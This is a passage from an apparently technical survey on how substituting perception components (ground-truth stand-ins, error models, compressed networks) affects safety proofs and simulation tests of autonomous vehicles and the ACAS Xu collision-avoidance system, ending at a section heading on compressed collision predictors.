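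The effects can also cancel each other out. A stand-in whose lower scores delay braking by one frame, but which answers 0.1 seconds sooner than the network, would stop the example vehicle in exactly the same place. A test of stopping distances would miss the delay, which would appear when a later version of the software added realistic processing time. The same error can also matter in one vehicle and not in another, so no theorem about detectors alone could settle whether it matters. Piazzoni and colleagues remark that one driving policy may handle wrong classes badly and false detections well, while another does the reverse.

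### Safety logic without scores

An engineer might reply that most of this is an argument against using confidence scores at all. Well-designed safety logic could take a plain list of objects with their positions and speeds, and use geometry to decide whether something is in the path and whether there is room to stop. Real systems come close to this. The object list that Piazzoni and colleagues describe contains a class, position, orientation, dimensions and perhaps a velocity for each object, but no confidence score.

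Such a design removes some of the problems, because there is no score to misread and a stand-in doesn't have to invent one. But several of the effects never depended on scores, and others only move to a different part of the software.

| Effect | What is left of it without scores |
|---|---|
| Shifted thresholds | The component must still decide which objects to list, so a shift appears as more missed or more false detections |
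| Unreachable branches | Branches that test a score disappear; branches for lost objects or disagreeing sensors can still lie idle |
| Accumulated evidence | Remains if the program counts detections and misses with fixed weights |
| Misses in a row | Remains in full |
| Dependent channels | Remains in full |
| Hidden delay | Remains in full |
| Outdated conformal cut-off | Remains if the program uses a conformal safety margin around each object |

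*ROG-Map* updates its cells from the number of hits and misses, with fixed weights and no score for each detection. The right weight for a hit follows from the formula for accumulated evidence and depends on the detector. If a detector reports a real pedestrian in 90% of frames and a non-existent one in 10%, a hit is worth $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$ and a miss $-2.2$, so a real pedestrian adds 1.76 per frame on average. Suppose a stricter component replaces it and reports real pedestrians in 60% of frames and non-existent ones in only 1%. Each hit is now stronger evidence and should count for 4.1. If the old weights stay in place, a real pedestrian adds 0.44 per frame on average, a quarter of the former rate.

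The conformal margin is a similar case. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) applies conformal prediction to the position of the detected box. It divides the largest coordinate error for each calibration object by a learned estimate of the case's difficulty, then uses a high quantile of the results to set the margin. The error calculation does not use confidence scores. If the engineer calibrates with a ground-truth stand-in, all the errors are zero and so is the margin, and the vehicle will later pass real pedestrians with no allowance for the detector's errors in locating them.

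## Formal proofs that use a simplified model of perception

A conformal margin covers most objects, but some engineers want a proof that a vehicle never leaves its lane, or a firm lower limit on the probability that it stops in time. Verification tools can provide this for braking rules and vehicle dynamics, which fit into a few equations, but a camera and a large network are too complex for them. LaneNet, a popular lane detector, takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, or 393,216 numbers each. When Hsieh, Li and colleagues wrote *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), they knew of no earlier proof for camera images larger than 16 by 16 black-and-white pixels. There is also no formula for how glare or worn paint changes an image. Researchers therefore replace the camera and network with a simple mathematical model, called an abstraction,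 and prove that the rest of the system is safe with it.

### When the proof carries over

Let $x$ be the true state of the vehicle, $e$ the environment (light, weather, road surface) and $h(x,e)$ what perception reports. The abstraction $M$ assigns a set of possible reports $M(x)$ to each state, and the proof must show that the vehicle stays safe whichever of them it receives. The abstraction is conservative if

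$$h(x,e) \in M(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } e.$$

If the abstraction $M$ allows every output the real detector can produce, the model includes everything the real system can do, so a safety proof for the model also holds for the real system. Suppose a pedestrian is 20 metres away and $M$ allows any reported distance from 18 to 23 metres. If the detector ever reports 25 metres, in any weather, the proof no longer covers the vehicle. In behavioural subtyping terms, $M$ is the specification and the real detector must be its subtype.

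A set that contains every conceivable report is always conservative, but it is useless because it lets perception report an empty road at every moment. A ground-truth stand-in is the least conservative abstraction because its set contains only the true report, so a proof that uses it covers only a detector that is never wrong.

Some abstractions use probabilities instead of sets. They give a range for the probability of each report, and the verification tool computes a lower limit on the probability of a safe outcome. That limit holds for the real system if the true probabilities lie within the ranges.

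### Sets of reports fitted around the truth

Hsieh and colleagues studied a small electric car, simulated at 2.8 m/s in a lane four metres wide. LaneNet and some further processing turn each image into two numbers, the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its angle to the lane. A steering controller uses them ten times a second. The car must never be more than two metres from the centre line, and the proof works by showing that a combined measure of the two errors never grows from one step to the next. The construction has five steps:

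1. Divide the states within 1.2 metres of the centre and 15 degrees of the lane's direction into cells, 160 in the finest version.
2. In each cell, fit a linear regression from the true values to LaneNet's outputs. This gives the centre of the set and includes the network's typical bias. A function made of such linear pieces is called piecewise affine.
3. Use an optimisation program to find the nearest report to that centre that would make the controller increase the error. The set is a disc with a slightly smaller radius.
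4. Check the controller's actual C code together with these sets, using a program called CBMC.
5. Collect at least 300 test images per cell and count how many of LaneNet's outputs fall inside the disc. Hsieh and colleagues call this share the precision.

The radius in step 3 depends on how much error the controller can tolerate, not on LaneNet's actual error. The sets are therefore safe by construction, and only the precision shows whether the proof applies to the real detector.

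With the finest grid, precision exceeded 90% in several cells. Given 300 images, the true precision in a cell is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured value, with 90% confidence. Near the centre of the lane, however, precision was close to zero, because a car with almost no error needs an almost exact report if its error must not grow at all. Hsieh and colleagues consider this harmless, since such a car is well inside its lane. When they required only that the error stay below a fixed limit, precision was no longer close to zero at the centre, but it stayed low where the danger is real, for cars far off-centre and at a large angle.

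Even with 90% precision, all ten reports in a given second would fall inside their sets only 35% of the time if the errors were independent. A report outside its set doesn't necessarily cause an accident, but the proof doesn't cover what happens after such a report. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading precision as a probability of safety, because they sampled positions and environments uniformly, which doesn't match how often these occur in real driving.

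They also ran 50 short simulations with LaneNet, with the coarsest abstraction and with perfect positions. On average, the car's real tracking error was very similar with LaneNet and with the abstraction, but it differed with perfect positions. A second study, of a robot that drives between rows of corn or tobacco, used a different network and controller and found nearly the same pattern of precision.

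### Confusion matrices turned into a Markov chain

Most teams already have a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a detector reports each class for each true class. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of Badithela's Caltech thesis, uses it to calculate the safety of a whole system. In the example, a car approaches a crosswalk along a road divided into one-metre cells. The car must stop in the last cell before the crosswalk if and only if a pedestrian is present, and it must not stop earlier.

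For each combination of cell and speed, the possible reports are pedestrian, other obstacle or nothing. The confusion matrix gives the probability of each report, and the controller determines where the car goes next after that report, so the probability of the report becomes the probability of the move. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. A program called a model checker then computes the probability that the car meets its requirements.

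Badithela applied this to PointPillars, a network that detects objects in lidar data, on 6,019 scans from the nuScenes driving dataset. Of 23,500 labelled pedestrians, the network classified 14,884 as pedestrians (a recall of 63%) and 650 as other obstacles, and missed 7,966. The resulting probabilities of correct behaviour were far below what is usually expected of such systems, which is a failure probability between one in a million and one in a billion. Badithela attributes this partly to using a single sensor and no tracking, which would keep a pedestrian on record through a frame in which the detector misses them.

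The thesis also challenges the habit of maximising recall for pedestrians. Raising recall usually lowers precision (here in the ordinary sense, the share of reported pedestrians that are real). In the matrix that Badithela uses for this comparison, the probability of reporting an obstacle as a pedestrian is $\tfrac{r}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{p}-1\right)$ for recall $r$ and precision $p$. If recall rises from 0.90 to 0.99 while precision falls from 0.90 to 0.60, this probability rises from 5% to 33% per observation. The car then stops more reliably for pedestrians, but it also stops for trash cans, which violates the requirements.

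This makes the car less safe only if a needless stop counts as a safety failure. It would be hard to justify leaving out a requirement against needless stops, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. Someone concerned only with the pedestrian at the crosswalk could still reject the example.

The computed probability also depends on how one counts correct detections. The car's decisions depend on whether there is a pedestrian, not how many there are, so Badithela also built matrices for statements such as "there is a pedestrian". In scenes where the only obstacles between 1 and 10 metres away were pedestrians, the network was right in 72% of cases when each statement covered the full circle around the car, and in 65% when it covered a patch about as wide as a car. The full-circle method counts the network as right even if it detects a pedestrian behind the car but misses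 another in front.

The calculation also works in reverse, giving the recall that a replacement detector would need. Badithela starts from a required probability of correct behaviour towards pedestrians, $0.99(1-0.1d)$ at distance $d$ between 1 and 10, and derives a minimum recall of $1.02-0.063d$, with a floor of 0.6. This is about 96% at distance 1 and 71% at distance 5.

These figures assume that the detector's errors at successive steps are independent, because the chain draws each report afresh from the matrix. If misses come in clusters, the real probability may be quite different. The chain also treats each measured frequency as the exact probability, however few observations it is based on.

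### Intervals instead of single estimates

If a detector finds an obstacle in all 100 test frames at some distance, its measured detection probability is 1, and a chain built from that figure assumes perfect detection there. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, use an interval instead. Their model is an interval Markov decision process, in which each probability may lie anywhere within a range and the model checker looks for the worst and best cases. They build it in three steps:

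1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability in each bin. This standard interval contains the true value at least as often as its stated confidence. To be 95% confident in all of 20 bins at once, each needs a confidence of $1 - 0.05/20 = 99.75\%$. For 100 detections in 100 frames, the interval then runs from 0.935 to 1.
3. Widen each interval, because the detection probability also changes within a bin. A logistic regression fitted to all the data estimates by how much.

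The test system was an emergency brake in CARLA, a driving simulator. A version of the YOLO11 network had to recognise a stationary red Toyota Prius, and the car had to stay more than five metres from it. The system braked at one of two strengths, depending on distance and speed, and did not brake in any frame without a detection. Cleaveland and colleagues fitted the model with 181,000 observations from 500 approaches at a constant 6 m/s. They then ran 500 trials with the brake active, starting 50 metres away at 20 m/s, and the car crashed in 330.

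With 95% confidence, the true crash probability was between 0.62 and 0.70. The full method's safety range was consistent with this at every bin width tested. Without the third step, the range was consistent only for narrow bins. A version with single estimates, the approach in an earlier paper by Badithela and co-authors, gave ranges that never contained the true safety probability.

The guarantee assumes that the logistic regression does not underestimate how much detection varies within a bin. Cleaveland and colleagues don't prove this, but they report that it was largely true in their case studies. The Clopper–Pearson formula also assumes that observations are independent, which is doubtful for 500 approaches with about 360 frames each. The intervals may therefore be too narrow, although the safety ranges here were wide enough to allow for that.

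### New conditions and new detectors

Each of these abstractions describes one detector under the conditions in its data. Hsieh and colleagues used three types of road, by day and at dawn. When they tested only on the two-lane road, precision rose because LaneNet's outputs varied less. Night or rain would probably make the outputs vary more and lower precision, but the proof would not show this because it includes neither condition.

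Cleaveland and colleagues fitted their model at 6 m/s and checked it at 20 m/s, so they did test it under somewhat different conditions. But they used the same simulator and the same Prius, and a parked car 30 metres away looks much the same at either speed. Fog or a different obstacle would be a harder test.

An engineer who replaces the detector must also measure the confusion matrix and the probability intervals again, but could keep the sets of Hsieh and colleagues, because the safety of those sets depends only on the controller and the vehicle. The engineer would then measure what share of the new detector's outputs fall inside the sets, which would take 48,000 images at 300 per cell. A high share would be good evidence for the replacement, but a low share would be harder to interpret. The sets are discs centred on LaneNet's bias, so a more accurate detector's outputs could fall outside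 them and still be safe.

### ACAS Xu: replacing a table with networks

In aviation, researchers have made the reverse substitution, replacing a deterministic component with a learned one. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses seven inputs, such as the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft, to select one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The original logic is a lookup table with a score for each advisory at 120 million grid points, and the system selects the advisory with the best score. The table takes up more than 2 GB, while older avionics have room for about 120 MB. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a 2.4 MB network to produce the same scores.

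A network can be compared with a table at every grid point, but it can't be compared with a camera on every possible image. The network's best advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of the grid points, or about 2.4 million. For turns, the two agreed in 90–94% of cases, up from 72–74% before Julian and colleagues changed the training to penalise errors that altered the ranking. Disagreements are not always errors, since in 1.5 million simulated encounters the network had 1.27 near mid-air collisions per 10,000, compared with 1.55 for the table. Julian and colleagues think the network interpolates better between grid points, where the table uses the nearest entry.

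But the network was 50 times slower, so they replaced it with 45 small ones. They then compared these with the table, which they had also revised, in 10 million encounters.

| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Probability of a reversed turn advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Revised table | 1.47 | 2.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1.85 | 4.8% |
| After removing a sharp jump in scores from the training data | 1.56 | 4.4% |
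| After also training with the downstream adjustments | 1.45 | 3.1% |

The downstream adjustments in the last row had caused a problem that comparing advisories didn't reveal. Before ACAS Xu selects an advisory, other code changes some of the scores, for instance to stop a strong turn from ending too early. The networks matched the table well until this code ran. Training had widened the gap between the networks' best and second-best scores, so the same adjustment changed the table's decision in many places where it didn't change the networks' decision. Julian and colleagues solved the problem by training the networks on the table's decisions after the adjustments.

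Average collision rates can still hide individual failures. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from near collisions to see whether an early set of 45 networks could lead to them. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys every advisory immediately and the intruder flies straight. Their program usually found a failure in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the way of a faster intruder behind it when the networks turned it back into the intruder's path. Random simulation was much less effective, finding an average of 0.07 failures per 1.5 million encounters when the aircraft started at different altitudes.

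Bak and Tran analysed the networks but not the table, so the compression may not have caused these failures. However, they proved safety for a restricted case, in which the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the program rounds the aircraft's state to a grid before running the networks. They point out that this rounding makes the networks behave like a large lookup table again.

Others have since tried to remove or at least contain the disagreements. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid that divides the inputs into boxes, uses a verification tool to check in each box whether the network's possible advisories are consistent with the table's, and stores extracts from the table. In an earlier study of this design, the network and table agreed at rates of 95.4% and 95.8% in the two best configurations, and the extracts needed only 162 kB and 39 kB.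 But the smaller of the two networks took up 122 MB, slightly more than the older avionics can hold. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, instead store the table as a graph of yes-or-no decisions that gives exactly the same advisories, and they can check safety properties directly on the graph.

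## Simulation experiments that replace the detector

A safety proof stops applying as soon as the detector outputs something that the proof's model of perception doesn't allow, but the vehicle may still drive safely. To find out, researchers run the complete driving software in a simulator and replace only the detector. The roads, the traffic and the planner, which here includes the safety logic, stay the same, so any difference in driving beyond random variation must come from the replacement. Most of these experiments compare a ground-truth stand-in with a perception error model, and some also run the detector itself on simulated sensor data.

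### How to build a perception error model

A perception error model imitates one particular detector, so its construction begins with a record of that detector's errors:

1. Run the detector on sensor data for which the true objects are known, and pair its detections with those objects in each frame. A true object without a partner is a miss, and a detection without a partner is a false detection.
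2. Choose features that predict errors, such as an object's distance, its class and how much of it is hidden.
3. Fit the probability of a miss for each combination of features, and a distribution of position errors for the objects that the detector did find.
4. In the simulator, take the true objects, decide at random which ones to drop, shift the positions of the rest, and pass the list to the planner.

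The pairing rule in step 1 affects every later step. In *PEM*, Piazzoni and colleagues allowed a detection to be paired with a true object up to 10 metres away. A detection eight metres from a pedestrian then counts as a found pedestrian with a large position error. With a two-metre limit, the detection would count as false and the pedestrian as missed. The two limits would therefore produce different error models from the same recordings, and a planner might handle one model better than the other.

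Piazzoni and colleagues ran the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on the 1,000 scenes of nuScenes. They divided the car's surroundings into 30-degree sectors and 10-metre rings, and used four levels of visibility. For each combination they estimated seven numbers, five of which describe the position error: its average and spread in distance and in direction, and the correlation between the distance and direction errors. Many combinations had little data, so they smoothed the estimates towards those of neighbouring zones.

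The other two numbers describe misses. They define a Markov chain with two states, detected and missed. Estimating them is a matter of counting:

$$P(\text{missed next} \mid \text{missed now}) = \frac{\text{number of times a miss followed a miss}}{\text{number of times anything followed a miss}}.$$

If 80 of 100 misses were followed by another miss, the probability that a miss continues into the next step is 0.8, and an average gap lasts $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ steps. If misses were independent but occurred at the same overall rate, gaps would be much shorter and late braking rarer. In their 2020 experiments, Piazzoni and colleagues set the chain by hand, choosing the share of time an object was missed and an average gap of up to ten seconds. Fitting the chain to recordings allows these values to be measured instead.

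But the nuScenes annotations come only twice a second, so the fitted chain contains no information about a pedestrian who disappears from the detector's output for a tenth of a second between them. In the running example, a gap that short resets the braking counter.

A greater limitation for the example vehicle is that these models produce no confidence score. They only decide whether an object is on the list, which builds one operating threshold into the model. For instance, one surrogate described below was trained on labels that treat every detection scoring under 0.3 as absent. That surrogate could help show when the vehicle would ignore a pedestrian, but not whether it would brake or call its fallback. To determine that, an engineer would also have to model how the scores vary from frame to frame.

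### A parked car behind a moving one

In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of component changes a braking manoeuvre. In the CARLA simulator, a car follows another at up to 50 km/h. The car in front suddenly changes lanes and reveals a parked car. The detector, a network called PIXOR, finds vehicles in simulated lidar data, and a filter estimates their speeds from successive detections.

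Sadeghi and colleagues trained a small neural network as a surrogate for this detector. Its inputs are each vehicle's true position, orientation, motion and size, and the percentage of it that is hidden. Its outputs are a detection probability and the average and spread of the position error. If $d_i$ records whether the detector found object $i$, $y_i$ is the reported position and $s_i$ the list of inputs, training maximises

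$$\sum_i \Bigl[\log p(d_i \mid s_i) + \mathbb{1}[d_i = 1]\,\log p(y_i \mid s_i)\Bigr].$$

The first term rewards good predictions of misses, and the second rewards good predictions of position, but only for objects that the detector found.

They also tested three simpler replacements. The first was a ground-truth stand-in. The second added random noise to the true positions and speeds but never missed a vehicle. The third used logistic regression to predict misses and reported exact positions for all other vehicles.

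| Component | Misses | Position errors | Peak braking (1 = full) | Time of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | 13.5 s |
| Learned surrogate | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | 13.5 s |
| Logistic regression | Yes | No | 0.518 | 15.8 s |
| True positions with noise | No | Yes | 0.378 | 19.0 s |
| True positions | No | No | 0.093 | 19.9 s |

The car braked as hard as it could with the real detector, but used less than a tenth of its braking power when it was given true positions instead. Anyone who watched only the second run would think the manoeuvre was easy.

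The planner's published code helps to explain the difference. It looks for slow vehicles in its lane up to 100 metres ahead and aims to stop 15 metres short of them. From speed $v$ and distance $d$, this requires a deceleration of

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(d-15)}.$$

A car travelling at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) needs to brake at a gentle 1.1 m/s² if a parked car is first reported at 100 metres, but at 4.8 m/s² if the first report comes at 35 metres. A ground-truth stand-in also ignores obstructions, so the planner could start slowing for the parked car while the car in front still hides it.

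The detector's position noise was typically about half a metre, which at 100 metres changes the required deceleration by less than 1%. A miss removes the object completely and delays braking until the next detection. This is why the car with noise but no misses behaved much like the car with ground truth. The two were 0.15 metres apart on average over the whole run, while each was 4.9 metres from the car with the real detector. The noisy version's higher peak came near the end of the manoeuvre, probably because half a metre is a large error when the car is almost at its stopping point.

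The logistic regression shows that adding many misses isn't enough to reproduce the detector's effect on driving. On the test data it found only 24% of the vehicles, compared with 48% for the detector, yet the car braked about half as hard as it did with the detector. Its misses coincided less often with the detector's. The learned surrogate found 53% of the vehicles and kept the car within an average of 0.40 metres of the detector's run.

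Each result is a single figure from one scenario, with no measure of variation between runs, even though three of the replacements draw random numbers. The scenario also depends on detecting a hidden car in time, so a parked car in plain view from the start would probably have produced smaller differences.

### Collisions and unfinished routes

In their second experiment, Sadeghi and colleagues used city and highway routes from the CARLA leaderboard, a public driving competition, and simulated about a hundred times as much driving as in the first. The detector was CenterPoint, another lidar network, and the planner followed a fixed path and braked in emergencies.

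| Result | Detector | Learned surrogate | True positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Median time between collisions | 41 s | 63 s | 471 s |
| Average share of route completed | 82% | 94% | 91% |

The ground-truth stand-in missed more than half of the vehicle collisions, and the median time between collisions was 11 times as long as with the detector. The surrogate came much closer to the detector's results on both measures, but still overestimated the median time by half.

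However, the surrogate did not reproduce the detector's effect on route completion any better than ground truth did. The detector sometimes reported a vehicle where there was only street furniture, and the planner stopped for it. The surrogate calculates errors only for objects that exist, so although it can miss a vehicle, it never reports a false one. The car therefore finished more routes with the surrogate than with the detector, because it had no false obstacles to stop for.

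This also affects the comparison of collisions, because a car that drives further has more chances to hit something. Dividing each count by the share of the route completed gives roughly 73, 67 and 25 vehicle collisions for complete routes, so the surrogate has slightly fewer collisions than the detector instead of slightly more. The adjustment is rough because it assumes that collisions are spread evenly along the routes, but it shows that the near match between 60 and 63 is partly a coincidence.

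Most perception error models, including Piazzoni's, leave out false detections. These are hard to add because the objects that cause them, such as signs or bushes, are often not on the simulator's list of road users. A vehicle tested with such a model could brake needlessly every few minutes on the road even if it never did so in simulation.

### Comparing a camera with lidar

An engineer who wants to remove an expensive lidar from a vehicle could use error models to estimate the consequences. Piazzoni and colleagues fitted separate models to Apollo's perception with only the front camera, with only lidar, and with camera, lidar and radar together. They connected each to Apollo's planner in the SVL driving simulator and ran three scenarios:

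- A pedestrian steps into the road in front of the car.
- The car approaches and follows a vehicle travelling at 7 m/s.
- Both happen together, so the vehicle in front may hide the pedestrian.

They ran each of the nine combinations 500 times, and each scenario another 250 times with error-free perception as a baseline. They measured the smallest distance between the car and the obstacle, and considered a distance of less than one metre as serious as a collision.

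| Sensors | Pedestrian | Vehicle ahead | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Lidar only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Share of runs in which the car came within one metre of the obstacle.*

The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two, but its position estimates were so inaccurate that the planner did not predict the coming collision. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed the change from no dangerous runs to 496 out of 500.

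This result limits what one can conclude from Sadeghi's braking task. Half a metre of noise hardly mattered for a parked car straight ahead, but larger errors can make a pedestrian appear to be outside the vehicle's path. Whether misses or position errors do more harm depends on their size and on the decision the planner has to make. The 10-metre pairing limit may also have contributed, since it lets very inaccurate detections enter the model as position errors.

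The combined scenario was safer for the camera car than the pedestrian-only scenario, because the vehicle ahead made it drive more slowly. Adding a hazard can therefore reduce failures, and a test set of difficult scenes isn't necessarily the most severe test for a weak detector.

Although lidar had no dangerous runs among the 500 in a scenario, the true rate there could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence, which would be alarming for a car that meets pedestrians every day. The three scenarios also cover only a few basic encounters. Piazzoni and colleagues publish no separate results for the error-free runs, so we can't tell how much wider the safety margins were with perfect perception than with lidar.

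### Objects hidden behind other objects

A ground-truth stand-in changes the test most clearly when there is occlusion, meaning that one object blocks the view of another. *CoPEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2022) describes a scenario in which a parked truck hides a pedestrian near a bus shelter. The pedestrian begins to cross when the car is 20 metres away and travelling at about 10 m/s. With true positions, the car's object list includes the pedestrian from the start, even while the truck is in the way, so the scenario no longer tests what its designers intended.

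With the braking of 7.5 m/s² assumed earlier, the car would need 6.7 metres to stop, so it would have to start braking within about 1.3 seconds of the pedestrian's first step. With a ground-truth stand-in, the car can use all of that time. In the error model, the probability of detection equals the fraction of the pedestrian that is visible, so some of that time passes before the car can react.

Piazzoni and colleagues looked through about 30 scenarios for interesting effects of occlusion, then adjusted this one so that it would succeed with true positions and fail when perception errors were large. Such a scenario is good for showing that a difference can occur, but it gives little evidence of how often one would occur in ordinary traffic.

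A common remedy is to drop objects at random, more often at greater distances. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* tests whether that is enough. It presents MIDAR, a lidar surrogate for traffic simulators, which track thousands of vehicles as simple boxes and produce no sensor data. For each vehicle, MIDAR traces the line of sight from the automated car and lists the other vehicles in the way. It also sends out 720 evenly spaced rays and counts how many reach the vehicle, repeating this at several heights because a lidar can detect a truck over the roof of a car. A neural network then predicts whether CenterPoint would have found the vehicle.

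With line-of-sight tracing, the AUC for distinguishing detected vehicles from missed ones was 0.94 on CARLA data and 0.86 on real lidar data from nuScenes. A simpler network that considered each vehicle separately reached 0.86 and 0.83. Tracing the line of sight therefore helped much more in CARLA than on real roads, where misses probably have more varied causes.

Like the other surrogates, MIDAR leaves out false detections. Its developers argue that these are rarer than misses, and in CARLA there were 1.5 false detections and 4.5 misses per frame. The simplification is much less convincing for real data. On nuScenes there were 2.7 false detections and 3.3 misses per frame, and more than a quarter of all reported vehicles did not exist.

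To measure the effect on decisions, the developers simulated a junction in Singapore where 3% of vehicles were automated and shared their detections with the traffic lights. The lights used the detections to predict arrivals and set the length of each green phase. Over ten runs, the average delay was 58 seconds per vehicle with perfect detection, 64 with random dropping and 77 with MIDAR. Compared with MIDAR, perfect detection understated the delay by 24% and random dropping by 17%.

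Random dropping used CenterPoint's own miss rates, from 3% within 10 metres to 79% beyond 50 metres, so the traffic-light controller received data on about as many vehicles as with MIDAR, but not the same ones. A vehicle dropped at random is often back on the list a moment later, but a queue hidden behind a bus stays hidden, so the controller treats that stretch of road as empty and ends the green phase early.

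The experiment did not include a real detector, so the 77-second delay is only MIDAR's estimate. A second version of MIDAR, without the ray count, had almost the same AUC on nuScenes but produced an average delay of 84 seconds. Its delay was longer in only five of the ten runs, so the difference may be due to chance. Even so, a good AUC doesn't determine the delay very precisely.

The developers' path-reconstruction test did include CenterPoint, running on simulated lidar from a stretch of highway. The average position error was 1.53 with CenterPoint's detections, 1.52 with MIDAR's, 1.37 with random dropping and 1.31 with perfect detection. Assuming perfect detection understated the error by 14%. This bias is much smaller than the one in Sadeghi's collision counts, perhaps because the reconstruction combines many observations, so a single miss seldom has much effect.

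### When the simulated sensor is too clean

The experiments so far that measured how a "real" detector affects driving or path reconstruction ran a real network on simulated sensor data. Sadeghi and colleagues tried to make CARLA's lidar realistic by adding noise and deleting 45% of its points at random. If the simulated sensor data are still easier to interpret than real data, the detector will make too few errors and an error model fitted to it will have the same bias, which no comparison inside the simulator can reveal.

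*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) made the comparison with a small physical car on an indoor track. The car used lidar to find obstacles and then planned a path around them. In the harder of two layouts, one obstacle stood on a bend and another immediately after it. Cameras around the track measured the obstacles' true positions, so the researchers could give these to the planner on the real car as well as in simulation. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

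| Test | Failures with the car's own perception | Failures with true positions |
|---|---|---|
| Real car and real sensors | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Complete simulation | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Replacing perception with true positions did not change the number of failures in simulation, but it eliminated all failures on the real car. A team that had only the simulator would have concluded from a well-controlled experiment that perception errors were harmless on this track.

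Two intermediate set-ups help to locate the cause. When the real car drove with fully simulated sensor data, it failed in two of eight runs, once at an obstacle where it had not failed on the real track. When the researchers inserted simulated obstacles into the real lidar data, it failed in four of eight runs, in the same ways as in the real test. Realistic movement alone therefore did not reproduce the failures, while real sensor data came much closer.

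There were only eight runs on each side, so a difference as large as four failures against none would arise by chance about one time in thirteen. The car was a hobby model, and its perception grouped nearby lidar points by a fixed rule instead of using a learned network. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems, though not necessarily as large, in full-size vehicles and better simulators.

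Simulation can also err in the other direction. The researchers tested a neural network that steered the same car directly from camera images. On the harder layout, it failed all five simulated runs but none of the five real ones. In another room, it failed none of the three simulated runs but all three real ones. Adding a fixed safety margin to the simulator's results can't correct for errors in both directions.

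Fitting an error model to real recordings avoids the simulated sensor but leaves nothing in the simulator to compare the model with. Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge that proper validation would require physical tests. As a weaker alternative, they suggest checking that the model's errors have the same size and distribution as the detector's. At the Singapore junction, however, random dropping matched the miss rates at every distance and still gave a different result from MIDAR. The check must therefore also cover which objects are missed and for how long.

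### The defence of ground-truth stand-ins

A ground-truth stand-in is meant to remove perception errors so that planner faults are easier to find. In Sadeghi's leaderboard runs, it left 23 vehicle collisions to investigate, compared with 60 of mixed origin when the detector was in place. Lambertenghi and colleagues used true positions for the same purpose. The real car completed all eight runs with them, so the researchers could rule out the planner as the sole cause of the four failures.

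The subtraction 60 − 23 = 37 doesn't show that the detector caused 37 collisions, because after the first missed detection the car reaches every later junction at a different moment and meets different traffic. Using true positions doesn't always give the fewest collisions, either. False detections make a car slow down, and Piazzoni's combined scenario showed that slower driving can prevent collisions that better perception would not.

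Using true positions also saves a lot of computation. On a laptop processor, a simulation step in Sadeghi's braking task took 1.64 seconds with the detector, 0.087 with the learned surrogate and 0.022 with true positions. Most of the difference between the surrogate and true positions came from calculating which vehicles were hidden. Simulating random errors also requires more runs. If a planner fails in 1% of runs, a conventional statistical test needs about 4,700 runs of each version to reliably detect a change that halves that rate.

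A programmer can make an error model as repeatable as true positions by starting its random number generator from the same value each time. An unchanged planner will then produce the same run. But if a new version brakes slightly earlier, the car will be in a different place when the next random number is drawn, and a miss that used to affect a distant van may now affect a pedestrian. The test may fail even though the planner has improved, so comparing two versions still takes many runs.

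## Laboratory measurements of compressed networks

Engineers can compare two components on recorded images without the many runs a simulator requires, because both components process identical input. Researchers have made such comparisons mostly with compressed networks. These learned stand-ins keep much of the original's pattern of errors, but they provide the best measurements of how much scores can change while the interface and most of the accuracy stay the same.

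### Pruning, quantisation and distillation

Pruning removes single weights, whole units (each of which computes one number) or entire layers from a trained network. Most methods estimate how much the output would change without each part and remove the parts with the smallest effect.

Quantisation stores the network's numbers less precisely, often as 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are about 0.0078 apart, and a weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.1255. A single weight of 10 would stretch the range to ±10 and the spacing to 0.078, so 0.1234 would become 0.157. Networks with a few very large values therefore tend to lose the most precision. Post-training quantisation rounds a finished network, while quantisation-aware training continues training with the rounding applied, so the weights can adapt.

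Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. An ordinary label gives only the object's class, such as pedestrian. If the teacher's logits for pedestrian, cyclist and car are 5, 2 and 0, its probabilities are 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006, so the student can also learn that this pedestrian looks more like a cyclist than a car. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 makes this easier to learn because the probabilities become 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26.

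### A collision predictor with half its units removed

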